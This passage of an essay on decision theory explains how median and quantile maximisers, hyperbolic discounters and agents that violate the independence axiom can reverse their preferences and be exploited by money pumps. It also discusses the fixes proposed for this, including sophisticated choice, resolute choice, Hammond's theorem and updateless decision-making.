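and it does this in the way that makes the lowest remaining result as high as possible. In the two-stage example, the agent ignores the whole of the branch that pays nothing. This leaves

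0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × q = 0.5,

so q is 1/6. At the choice, the agent should therefore maximise the quantile at 1/6. This is $100 for the sure payment and nothing for the gamble, so the agent takes the $100, as it planned.

The agent has to remember this new level, just as the best-reward agent had to remember its largest reward. Li and colleagues point out that the level falls after good luck, which makes the agent more cautious, and rises after bad luck. The calculation is manageable if rewards are whole numbers of limited size, but it can grow exponentially if they aren't.

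The repair finds the plan with the best median at the start and gives the agent a way to follow it, but it doesn't make the agent's later medians agree with the plan. When the agent reaches the choice, the gamble still has the higher median.

### Redefining the agent's goal

De Castro and Galvao take the opposite approach. They keep the backward calculation and change what the agent wants, so that the calculation is right by definition. At each step, the value of a plan is

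Vₜ = uₜ + β·Q[Vₜ₊₁].

Here uₜ is the agent's utility in the current period, β is a discount factor that makes later utility count for less, and Q is the chosen quantile of the plan's value in the next period. The agent takes a quantile in each period, so it computes a quantile of quantiles rather than a quantile of its total utility.

They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent. If two plans begin in the same way and one is at least as good as the other after every possible event in the next period, it is also at least as good now. The proof is short, because raising every possible value of Vₜ₊₁ can't lower its quantile.

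In the two-stage example, if we ignore discounting, a median-based agent of this kind values the gamble at $1,000 from the start, so it plans to gamble and does. But it has a 64% chance of getting nothing, so it no longer chooses the plan with the best typical result, which is what made the median attractive.

The gap between the agent's values and its prospects can become enormous with more steps. For example, two tickets might each depend on ten independent draws. The agent sees the draws one at a time, and any prize comes at the end.

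| Ticket pays $1,000 if the agent | True chance of winning | Value, one median at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Wins all ten draws, each with a 60% chance | 0.6% | $1,000 |
| Wins at least one of ten draws, each with a 40% chance | 99.4% | $0 |

Before the last draw of the first ticket, an agent that has won every draw so far has a 60% chance of the prize, so it values the ticket at $1,000. It then applies the same reasoning to each earlier draw. For the second ticket, an agent that hasn't yet won has only a 40% chance of winning each draw, so it values the ticket at nothing. It therefore prefers the first ticket, which is a dominated choice.

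The preferences also depend on when the agent gets information. If it saw all ten draws at once, it would value the first ticket at nothing and the second at $1,000. De Castro and Galvao assume that information arrives in a fixed order. They infer from dynamic consistency that nobody can use a money pump against the agent, but the tickets show that it can still choose badly.

Economists have other reasons for interest in the model. With ordinary expected utility and discounting, the same utility function determines how cautious a person is and how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. In *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (2025), the quantile determines caution, and the utility function determines only how people spread their spending over time. De Castro, Galvao and Nunes apply the model to saving and job search, and cite an experiment in which quantile preferences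 described between 30% and 50% of people better than expected utility did. This supports using quantiles to predict choices, but it isn't a reason to value a 0.6% chance of $1,000 at $1,000.

Even consistent preferences don't guarantee that an agent will carry out its plan. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes the consistency of a system of preferences from the consistency of a particular policy. According to *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018), if the preferences are consistent in the sense above and only one plan is best, the agent will carry out that plan. If several plans tie for best, the preferences must meet a stricter condition to guarantee this.

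An agent that scores each decision separately by its median payoff fails this stricter condition. Suppose it has a 60% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise it chooses between a sure $100 and a sure $1,000. At the start, the median payoff is zero whichever amount it plans to take, so it is willing to plan to take the $100. If it reaches the choice, it will take the $1,000 instead.

### An investor who wants the highest median

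*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) studies an investor who wants the highest median wealth at a fixed final date, and who keeps that goal even though it makes their preferences time-inconsistent. The investor can trade at any time between a safe asset and several risky ones. The strategy with the highest median changes as time passes, even though the investor knew all the odds in advance.

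They compare three ways of behaving. A committed investor chooses the best strategy at the start and must keep to it. This strategy can require arbitrarily large investments in risky assets, and it caps final wealth. A naive investor always follows the strategy that looks best at the moment, takes unlimited risks as the final date approaches, and always has a lower median than the third type.

The third type, the sophisticated investor, treats future decisions as if other people would make them and looks for a strategy that no future self will want to change. One group of researchers found that, among strategies in which the amount in risky assets is a straight-line function of wealth, this investor must choose a minimum level of wealth to protect and invest everything above it using Kelly's growth-maximising strategy.

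For example, suppose the investor protects $50,000 and Kelly's method would put half of the rest in risky assets. Ignoring interest, someone with $100,000 would put $25,000 in risky assets, or 25% of their wealth. Someone with $200,000 would put in $75,000, or 37.5%. He and colleagues suggest that this could explain why richer households tend to hold a larger share of their wealth in risky assets.

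The theory doesn't determine how much to protect. A lower minimum gives a higher median at every point, but the investor could end up with less. The result also applies only to the median. An investor who maximises any lower quantile puts nothing in risky assets, and for higher quantiles there is no strategy of this form that all future selves would accept. It is hard to see the result as a guide for ordinary savers when an investor who wanted the 49% quantile would behave very differently from one who wanted the median.

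### Reversals caused by time alone

Preferences can also reverse when the outcomes are certain. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.2n, where n is the number of days it must wait. This is hyperbolic discounting.

| | $100 | $110, a day later |
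|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 14.3 | **15.3** |
| On the day of the first payment | **100** | 91.7 |

The agent is indifferent when the first payment is five days away, and after that it prefers the $100. Waiting one more day makes little difference to a payment a month away, but a lot of difference to one available now.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed reversals of this kind. He showed that an agent that discounts a reward only according to how far away it is can avoid them only by discounting geometrically, which means that each extra day of waiting reduces the reward's value by the same percentage. He proposed that other agents, if they can't bind themselves, choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, as a sophisticated chooser does.

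Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extend Strotz's result to agents whose way of discounting can change as they get older. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward it will receive at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is some number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ·d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

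The agent can multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, since this doesn't affect which plan is best, but it can't change their proportions. If the ratio between the weights for two dates changed, we could choose the size of a reward at each date so that the agent's preference between the two rewards reversed.

Strotz's result follows from this. If the weights depend only on delay, each weight moves one place along when a step passes. This shift has the same effect as multiplying all the weights by a constant only if each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it.

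Weights that depend only on the date can follow any pattern without making an agent time-inconsistent. For example, an agent is time-consistent if it cares equally about all rewards up to a fixed date and ignores later ones. But an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is time-inconsistent, because as time passes it starts to care about rewards that it used to ignore.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which these reversals leave an agent with nothing. The agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits: ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. The agent considers only the current step and the next one. At the first step, it can have ½ now or ⅔ by waiting, so it plans to collect at the second step. At the second step, it can have ¾ by waiting again, so it changes its plan. The same thing happens at every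 later step, so it never collects the reward.

An agent with geometric discounting doesn't reverse its preferences in this way. If each step of waiting reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the agent initially values the first four rewards (½, ⅔, ¾ and ⅘) at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583. It plans to collect ¾ at the third step, and it follows that plan.

Programs that play games such as chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely suffer much from inconsistency, probably because most games don't reward players in this way. They also prove that an agent whose discounting is very nearly consistent can lose only a little, judged by its original weights, so small rounding errors in geometric discounting won't lead to endless delay.

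In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) describe time-inconsistency as a result of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. This description fits the agent that never collects its reward because it always expects to collect at the next step. But He and colleagues' sophisticated investor predicts every future decision correctly and still has preferences that conflict over time. Good planning only helps the investor deal with the conflict.

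### Agents with no plan to reverse

An agent that looks one step ahead would collect the ½ immediately, because it chooses between ½ and nothing. It does better than the agent that looks two steps ahead, so looking further ahead doesn't always help an agent that keeps changing its plans.

This agent has no preference today about what it will do tomorrow, so it never abandons a plan that it preferred. It still counts as time-inconsistent under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because the weight it gives to tomorrow's rewards will rise from zero when tomorrow comes.

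An agent that scores each decision separately will rank tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow, provided it applies the same function to the same gains and losses. The loss-averse agent reversed its preference only because it first scored two bets as a package and then scored the second alone. If it had scored each bet separately from the start, it would have refused both, and its preference would not have reversed.

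But a separate scorer can still choose a dominated combination. If we offer it Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions on different days, it takes the sure gain on Monday and gambles on the loss on Tuesday. It would have made the same choice about Tuesday's decision if we had asked on Monday, so its preferences don't reverse. Yet together, the two options it turned down would have left it $10 better off at the same odds.

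## Trades that turn a reversal into a loss

The loss-averse agent wants to take a pair of Samuelson's bets, but after the first bet it wants to skip the second. A trader can charge it one fee to enter the pair and another to leave.

Suppose the agent has agreed to play one bet, which it scores at −25. The trader offers to add a second bet for $5. After subtracting the $5 from each outcome, the agent scores the pair at about 18, so it pays. After the first toss, it resets its starting point and scores the second bet at −25. The trader now offers to cancel that bet for another $5. The agent scores a $5 loss at only −12.5, so it pays again. It ends up with the result of the first bet, which it would have had anyway, minus $10.

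The trader runs no risk with this customer, because the second toss never happens. If the agent had started with no bet, it would still have paid $5 to enter the pair and $5 to leave, mistakenly spending $10 on a single bet that it could have had for free. But the trader would have lost $40 on the deal, because supplying the first bet would have cost $50 on average.

The median maximiser faces a first draw with a 40% chance of leaving it with nothing. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure $100 and a 60% chance of $1,000. Suppose it will get the gamble unless it pays to switch. Before the first draw, paying $1 to switch to the $100 raises its median payoff from zero to $99, so it pays. If it reaches the choice, the gamble has the higher median, so it pays another $1 to switch back. It then has the gamble it started with and $2 less. If the first draw goes badly, it gets nothing either way and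 has lost the first $1.

Both agents would pay much more than this:

| | Loss-averse agent | Median maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| What it has at the start | One bet | A 36% chance of $1,000 |
| Most it will pay for the first trade | about $36 | almost $100 |
| Most it will pay to undo that trade | almost $10 | almost $900 |

At the highest prices, the median maximiser roughly breaks even if it wins the $1,000 and loses money otherwise. The trader collects about $640 on average from an agent whose original prospect had an expected value of $360.

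We can tell both agents about both offers in advance. If they are naive, they still buy, because each expects to keep to its plan and refuse the second offer.

A sophisticated median maximiser refuses the first $1 trade because it knows it would pay to undo it. But this leaves it with the gamble. At the start, the gamble's median is zero, so the agent would rather plan on the $100 and will pay for a contract that takes away its later choice. If the contract costs $60, the agent has a 60% chance of gaining $40 and a 40% chance of losing $60. Its median is $40, so it signs, as it would at any price below $100. Yet it could have had a 60% chance of $100, with no risk of a loss, by taking the $100 when the time came.

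### Pumps that repeat and pumps that work once

*Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of pump. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly where it started, before any of its gambles have paid out. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, but some of its gambles may have paid out in the meantime.

Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, so he is open to a strong pump. After three trades he has his original computer back, and the trader can start again. Each round costs him $3, so his $100 lasts 33 rounds. A strong pump can therefore take everything an agent has, unless the agent's preferences change first. The median maximiser is open only to a weak pump. After the first draw, the trader can't sell the maximiser the first switch again until the maximiser has a new gamble of the same kind.

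Armstrong links each kind of pump to one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He assumes that preferences are complete and continuous, and that they don't depend on how the options are described. He first shows that an agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. A strong pump requires a chain of trades that returns to its starting point, in which the agent likes each new item at least as much as the last and at least one of them more. Transitivity rules out such a chain. If transitivity fails, then for some options A, B and C, the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but prefers C to A, so a trader can build the chain from these three options.

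His second result is that an agent with transitive preferences is immune to weak pumps if and only if it satisfies independence. For the proof, he states independence in a different form:

If the agent prefers (A with probability p, otherwise C) to (B with probability p, otherwise D), then it must prefer A to B or C to D.

Suppose an agent prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and D, even though it likes B at least as much as A, and D at least as much as C. If it holds the second mixture, the trader can sell it a binding contract to exchange B for A, or D for C, after the draw. After the draw, the agent is willing to exchange back. The median maximiser is such an agent when A is the sure $100, B is the gamble, and C and D are both nothing.

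An agent that satisfies independence pays for a contract only if at least one result of the draw would leave the agent strictly better off. If that result occurs, the agent won't give up its gain for nothing, so the trader can't be certain of returning it to its original position.

The link between money pumps and transitivity is weaker if an agent can refuse trades it is indifferent to. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. This person violates transitivity but has no cycle of strict preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump argument doesn't cover such cases. Armstrong suggests adding a tiny gift to each trade the agent is indifferent to, so that the agent accepts, and recovering the gifts later.

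The loss-averse agent shows that obeying independence at every moment doesn't prevent exploitation. At any given time, it maximises the expected value of a utility function, so it satisfies all the axioms. The trader still profits because that utility function changes when the agent's starting point does. Armstrong's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that preferences stay the same.

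A reader of Armstrong's post objected to this assumption. An agent that violates independence might like B at least as much as A before the draw but prefer A afterwards, and so refuse to trade back. The agents that Border and Segal describe, which still consider what could have happened, change their preferences in this way. The link between weak pumps and independence therefore holds only for agents that disregard what can no longer happen.

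### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from explicit assumptions about how an agent behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events. The agent has a rule for choosing in every finite tree, and this rule meets two conditions:

- **Consistency.** At any point in a tree, the agent makes the choice it would make if the tree began there.
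- **Consequences only.** If two trees offer the same probability distributions over final results, the agent chooses the same distributions in both.

Hammond proved that such an agent ranks all gambles completely and transitively, and that its ranking satisfies independence. If the ranking is also continuous, the agent maximises expected utility.

We can see why independence follows by writing the median maximiser's problem as two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between $100 and the gamble after winning the 60% draw. In the second, it chooses between a 60% chance of $100 and a 36% chance of $1,000 before any draw. Both trees offer the same two distributions, so the consequences condition requires the agent to choose the same one in both. The consistency condition requires its choice after the draw in the first tree to match the choice it would make between $100 and the gamble with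 no earlier draw. So adding a 40% chance of nothing to both options can't change which one it chooses, as independence requires.

The median maximiser takes the gamble in the first tree and the ticket for $100 in the second, so it must break one of Hammond's conditions. It breaks the consequences condition if it reconsiders after the draw, and the consistency condition if it keeps to its plan.

Hammond's theorem shows that an agent that violates independence must give up something else. It doesn't involve a trader or a loss, and someone who thinks it reasonable to consider what might have happened won't mind giving up the consistency condition.

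### Gustafsson's argument from dominance

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, tries to show that violating independence makes an agent act against its own preferences. His main target is a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, with prizes in francs:

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
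|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | – |
| 4 | 90% | – | 10% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gustafsson combines these choices using a coin toss. The agent chooses between gambles 1 and 2 after heads, and between gambles 3 and 4 after tails. Gambles 1 and 4 carry a small fee, but the agent prefers them enough to pay it.

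| Plan | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for gamble 1 after heads and gamble 4 after tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Take gamble 2 after heads and gamble 3 after tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |

The agent pays the fee whichever way the coin lands, but gets the same chances of each prize as it could have had for free.

The argument has four premises:

- **Continuity of strict preference.** If an agent prefers one prospect to another, it still prefers the first when every one of its outcomes becomes slightly worse, provided the change is small enough. This allows the trader to charge a fee.
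- **Dominance.** If we can pair every outcome of one prospect with an equally likely but worse outcome of another, the agent must prefer the first prospect.
- **Prospect guidance.** At every point it might reach, an agent doesn't follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan available from there.
- **Preferential invulnerability.** Rational preferences can't force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation.

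Prospect guidance requires the agent to pay after heads and to pay after tails. Dominance requires it to prefer the free plan before the toss, so prospect guidance also forbids the plan of paying after either result. The agent can't meet all these requirements, so preferential invulnerability implies that its preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson chose the dominance premise so that his opponents would accept it. Lara Buchak, who defends the preferences that Allais described, accepts a stronger version of it. The dispute is therefore mainly about prospect guidance.

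Agents like the median maximiser violate independence more directly, because their preference between two options reverses when we add the same chance of a third outcome to both. Gustafsson's argument against them uses a tree from Hammond and relies only on prospect guidance and preferential invulnerability. Before the draw, the median maximiser prefers the plan to take the $100, so it must not follow the plan to gamble. At the choice, it prefers the gamble, so it must not take the $100. No plan is allowed at both times. Gustafsson adds an initial offer that turns this case into a money pump, in which the agent pays in advance to avoid its later choice. The median maximiser's $60 contract is an example.

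These arguments rule out reversals, but expected utility theory requires more than that. Gustafsson gives a deliberately implausible rule as an example. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a gamble's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. An agent that follows this rule prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if we mix each with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score zero, so the agent becomes indifferent between them without reversing its preference.

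To rule this out, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle, on which improving one possible outcome makes the whole prospect better. Suppose the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures that contain them. If A is made slightly worse, but the agent still prefers it to B, the stronger dominance principle implies that A's mixture is also worse than before. The agent now prefers B's mixture to A's, so the preference reverses and the earlier argument applies.

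A median maximiser doesn't satisfy the stronger principle, because raising a prize it has only a small chance of winning can leave its median unchanged. But the argument that uses only two premises still applies to its reversals. To avoid this argument, it would have to reject prospect guidance, for example by choosing a whole policy in advance and keeping to it.

### Pumps for agents that look ahead

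For a long time, many philosophers thought that an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid exploitation by looking ahead. Rabinowicz argued this in *Money Pump with Foresight*, but in 1997 he found that a trader who persists after being refused can exploit even an agent who looks ahead.

Suppose there are three stages, and whenever Alex refuses an offer, the trader repeats it at the next stage. At the last stage, Alex will accept whatever trade the trader offers, because no more offers will follow. At the second stage, he knows he will trade at the last stage whatever he does now. If he refuses, he will make one fewer trade and end up with a computer he likes less, even counting the dollar he saves, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, so he makes all three trades and gets his own computer back for $3.

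This argument assumes that Alex would still trust himself to choose rationally after refusing an offer that he rationally should have accepted. He might instead take the refusal as evidence that he makes mistakes. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump that ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. If Alex starts with computer A, the offers are:

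1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

At the third offer, Alex would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second offer, his real choice is therefore between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer, his real choice is between B and A with $1 less, so he pays the dollar. He could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows he would accept the second.

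The same method can extract more than $1 million in a single payment. Suppose a richer agent with Alex's preferences would always pay one more cent to move up a step in the cycle, however much it had already agreed to pay. The trader draws up a very long list of offers. The first lets the agent keep A for slightly more than $1 million, and each later offer costs one cent less and is for the computer one step down the cycle. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it accepts the first.

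Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss a pump by Tom Dougherty that doesn't require the agent to predict its own choices. Suppose Alex starts with one computer of each type, A, B and C. He can exchange an A for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A, paying for the last exchange. If his preference for each exchange doesn't depend on what else he owns, he wants to make each one regardless of the other two, and he ends up with the same three computers and less money. This independence condition is close to separate scoring, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider it too restrictive for a general argument against cyclic preferences.

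### Does being exploitable make an agent irrational?

Rabinowicz thinks that a pump can't prove irrationality by itself. His reason is that an agent can be exploitable because it expects to become less rational. Suppose you think there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash you tomorrow into giving a certain claim a probability of only 50%. You also think that if this happens, the claim will still have a 75% chance of being true. A trader offers you three deals:

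- Today, you can pay $1 for a bet that returns $5 if the brainwashing happens.
- Today, you can pay $15 for a bet that returns $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
- Tomorrow, if the brainwashing has happened, you can sell the second bet back for $10.

Each deal is fair by your estimates when you accept it, but you lose $1 whether or not you are brainwashed. If you are, you gain $4 on the first bet and lose $5 on the second. This can happen even if your present estimates are sensible. Rabinowicz shows that looking ahead may not protect you if the trader will make the third offer whatever you do today.

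Alex can't use this excuse, because he doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. Rabinowicz therefore adds the example of a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can get the wife to exchange x for y, the husband to exchange y for z, and the wife to exchange z for x, charging for each trade. Neither of them has irrational preferences, and Rabinowicz thinks the same can be true of one person's decisions at different times. He considers self-control useful but doesn't think rationality requires it.

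*Money-Pump Arguments* attributes the problem to the preferences rather than to any single choice. Alex's decision to pay $1 is sensible, since he knows what he would do if he refused. The fault lies in his preferences, which stop him from keeping his computer for free. This is a good answer for Alex, because the preferences are all his and don't change. The median maximiser is more like the couple, because it ranks the $100 and the gamble differently before and after the draw. But the couple can at least explain their disagreement by saying that they are two people who want different things, while the median maximiser needs another justification for disagreeing with itself when nothing unexpected has happened.

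### Would anyone offer these trades?

Most people will never meet a trader who knows their preferences, owns the right goods and makes the offers in the right order. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so a money pump only has to be possible, however unlikely it is. But this reply only concerns whether preferences are rational. The book doesn't claim that people with cyclic preferences will probably suffer for them, so it gives no reason to expect large losses in ordinary life.

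Armstrong accepts that people violate the axioms and suffer only moderate exploitation. He concludes that their behaviour must come closer to expected utility when someone tries to exploit them. One reader of his post expected people to reply that they would notice the exploitation after a round or two and stop trading. The reader thought this defence would fail if several traders divided the trades among themselves over several years. Even if the defence works, it requires the person to abandon their original preferences when someone tries to exploit them.

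A loss to a trader who knows more than the agent doesn't count as a money pump. One reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of an investor who pays a fund manager and would have done just as well alone. Another answered that the manager exploits ignorance rather than strange preferences. The pumps in this section work even if the trader doesn't know how any draw will turn out and announces every offer in advance.

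Another objection is that making one choice doesn't commit anyone to a series of trades. Rabinowicz credits Frederic Schick with the point that a person can find each deal attractive on its own and still refuse the package, because a package needn't be worth the sum of its parts. This is a good defence for someone who considers the package, but an agent that scores each decision separately never does. It also doesn't help much if the deals arrive over time and refusing the early ones won't prevent the later ones.

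Someone might also refuse to trade unless the new item is clearly better. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed requiring a 10% improvement, in case something went wrong with the exchange. Another reader agreed that this would prevent pumping but pointed out that the person would miss some guaranteed gains. The rule doesn't violate any axiom if exchanges really are that risky. If they aren't, Armstrong suggested, a trader could sell the person overpriced insurance against failed exchanges.

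Some losses don't require a trader at all. Nobody made an offer to the agent that kept postponing its precautions.

### Yudkowsky's switch

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, uses a pump to criticise a simpler version of Allais's choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Second choice | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

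Most people choose A in the first case and B in the second. But each option in the second case is the corresponding option from the first, mixed with a 66% chance of getting nothing.

Yudkowsky imagines that someone will roll a hundred-sided die at noon. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you get nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05 you receive $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B. The switch starts at A. Before noon, you face the second choice in the table, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, which leaves you with the first choice in the table, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A. You have lost two cents, and the switch is where it started.

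This is a weak money pump with the same structure as the median maximiser's. If the die had ended the game, you would have lost only one penny, but you would still have been better off leaving the switch alone.

Yudkowsky presents Allais as defending the preferences of people in an experiment. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person may choose, not how real people do. If so, Yudkowsky can't answer him just by saying that people make mistakes. He needs the money pump, or some other argument, to show that these preferences are a mistake.

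One commenter on Yudkowsky's post would be happy to pay both pennies and wouldn't regret it, just as they don't regret paying for insurance when they stay healthy. The comparison is reasonable for the second penny, which removes a 1-in-34 risk of getting nothing. But the switch started at A, so the commenter would have had that protection for free if they hadn't paid the first penny to move it.

Another commenter would predict the second payment and leave the switch at A. This saves the pennies, but a trader could still make money from them. Suppose moving the switch is free, but the trader will lock it at B before noon for $10. If the commenter prefers B strongly enough at that time, they will buy the lock, even though they could have had B for free by moving the switch and then leaving it alone.

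Several other commenters said that certainty is valuable in itself. Suppose someone values a gamble at its average payout but also values knowing that they will be paid. In the first choice, B pays about $26,206 on average, so they choose A, the certain payment, if certainty is worth more than about $2,206 to them. In the second choice, if a single draw settles everything, neither option is certain, so they choose B, which pays $8,910 on average, over A, which pays $8,160. These are the preferences that Yudkowsky criticises.

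But this person wouldn't pay the first penny. In the game with the switch, if they survive the noon roll with the switch at A, they know for the next five minutes that they will receive $24,000. If they value that certainty at more than $2,206, A is the better setting both before and after noon. They maximise the expected value of their whole history, including how it feels, so their preferences satisfy independence.

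The pump therefore works only against someone who prefers B before noon even though they know A would give them certainty after the roll. Choosing B in a single draw doesn't show that someone has this preference. To find out, Yudkowsky would have to offer them the switch.

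## Choosing a whole policy in advance

A trader can profit from the median maximiser because the agent makes a new plan after the first draw. The agent can prevent this by ranking all its policies once, before anything happens, and carrying out the highest-ranked one even if it later prefers another. It can rank them by their medians or by almost any other rule.

### How a fixed policy stops the trades

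In the trader's game, the agent can pay $1 before the first draw to exchange its gamble for a sure $100, and another $1 after the draw to change back. It has three policies:

| Policy | Misses out (40%) | Gamble would lose (24%) | Gamble would win (36%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Switch to the $100 and keep it | −$1 | $99 | $99 | **$99** |
| Switch to the $100, then back | −$1 | −$2 | $998 | −$1 |

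The trader wants the agent to follow the third policy, which has the lowest median. The agent chooses the second policy, so it pays the first dollar and refuses the later offer. It started with the gamble and now has the $100, so it hasn't paid for something it could have kept for free.

The agent also refuses the $60 contract that a sophisticated median maximiser signs to prevent itself from choosing later. If the agent can choose the $100 for free after the draw, planning to do so gives it a median of $100, while signing the contract gives it a median of $40.

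The same reasoning protects an agent with almost any other rule. In a money pump, accepting the trades leaves the agent with what it would have had anyway, minus a fee. A policy of refusing every trade is also available, and it leaves the agent with more money in every case. If the agent's rule always prefers a sure improvement, it won't choose the policy of accepting the trades.

Alex's preferences are circular, so whichever policy he considers choosing in advance, he prefers another. He starts with computer C and can pay $1 to swap it for B, $1 more to swap B for A, and $1 more to get C back. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule for such cases, which rejects an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. The rule rejects the plan of making all three swaps, because keeping C for free beats that plan and everything that plan beats. But a naive Alex can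 still make all three swaps under this rule. Once he holds A, he can no longer keep C for free, so nothing rules out the last swap. If he had fixed his plan at the start, he would have kept C or stopped at B or A.

This protection requires the agent to follow its policy even when it would now prefer to do something else. After the first draw, the median maximiser would rather have the gamble, but it has to take the $100. The agent with 20,000 dangerous days has this problem for much longer, because once it has used its 6,931 unprotected days, it must take precautions on every remaining day, although a new calculation would always let it put them off.

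### Resolute choice and risks already borne

Edward McClennen developed this approach as a theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Kendiukhov (2026), in the LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom*, summarises it as evaluating the whole decision tree in advance, choosing the best plan and carrying it out without re-evaluating it. He compares this to keeping a commitment that was worth making but has become a burden.

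A resolute chooser rejects the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. Hammond's theorem derives independence from this kind of forward-looking choice together with a requirement that the agent keep to its plans. Kendiukhov argues that keeping to plans is enough to stop a trader from exploiting the agent, so an agent can give up the forward-looking requirement and violate independence safely.

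Kendiukhov originally claimed that sophisticated choosers were also safe from money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, as the median maximiser does when it signs the $60 contract. Kendiukhov added a correction and now argues that resolute choosers are immune to money pumps in a way that sophisticated choosers aren't.

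Machina proposed a different version, which Border and Segal built on. The agent doesn't have to override its preferences, because a risk it has already borne can still matter to it. A median maximiser of this kind still counts the 40% chance of nothing after escaping it. It therefore compares a median of $100 with a median of zero, as it did at the start, and prefers the $100. If the 40% branch had paid $2,000 instead of nothing, the agent would prefer the gamble at both times.

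Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She has no favourite, but she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. If she ignored earlier tosses, she would have a reason to keep tossing forever.

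The mother's answer is sensible, but it may not violate independence. *Why you must maximize expected utility* (Fallenstein, 2012) discusses a parent who has one old car to give to two children. The parent can prefer tossing a coin to choosing the younger child, even if that child gets the car either way, because winning the car in a coin toss and being chosen for it are different outcomes. Fallenstein also asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide, if each child had a 50% chance of being chosen. If not, the parent cares about something other than the probabilities.

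It's harder to explain why the median maximiser should care about a past risk that didn't materialise. Nobody was treated fairly or unfairly, and the maximiser has the same money either way. One commenter on Kendiukhov's essay noted that if past risks can matter, the sunk cost fallacy might not always be a fallacy.

### Refusing to forget what might have happened

Armstrong also wants the agent to choose once among all its policies. He adds that choosing the policy with the best median violates independence, but that there is almost certainly some utility function that would lead an agent to follow the same policy. Once the agent has chosen its policy, it can therefore behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser.

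We can construct such a function for the median. If m is the highest median that any policy offers, the function assigns 1 to every total of at least m and 0 to every lower total. The chance of scoring 1 is at least 50% for a policy with a median of m and less than 50% for any policy with a lower median. Maximising the expected score therefore selects a policy with the highest median.

In the two-stage example, m is $100. At the start, the plan to take the $100 has a 60% chance of reaching this mark, and the plan to gamble has a 36% chance. When the agent reaches the choice, the chances are 100% and 60%, so it still prefers the $100. The agent no longer reverses its preferences, but it now cares about a pass mark it set before the first draw instead of the median of its remaining options.

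Scott Garrabrant rejects expected utility maximisation as a mistaken concept. In a 2022 comment quoted by Kendiukhov, he says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". He thinks this is wrong, and that the discovery of updateless choice should have made that obvious.

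An updateless agent uses its observations to identify its situation, but it still cares about the possibilities they rule out. It works out which policy would have been best to adopt at the start, then does what that policy prescribes for that situation.

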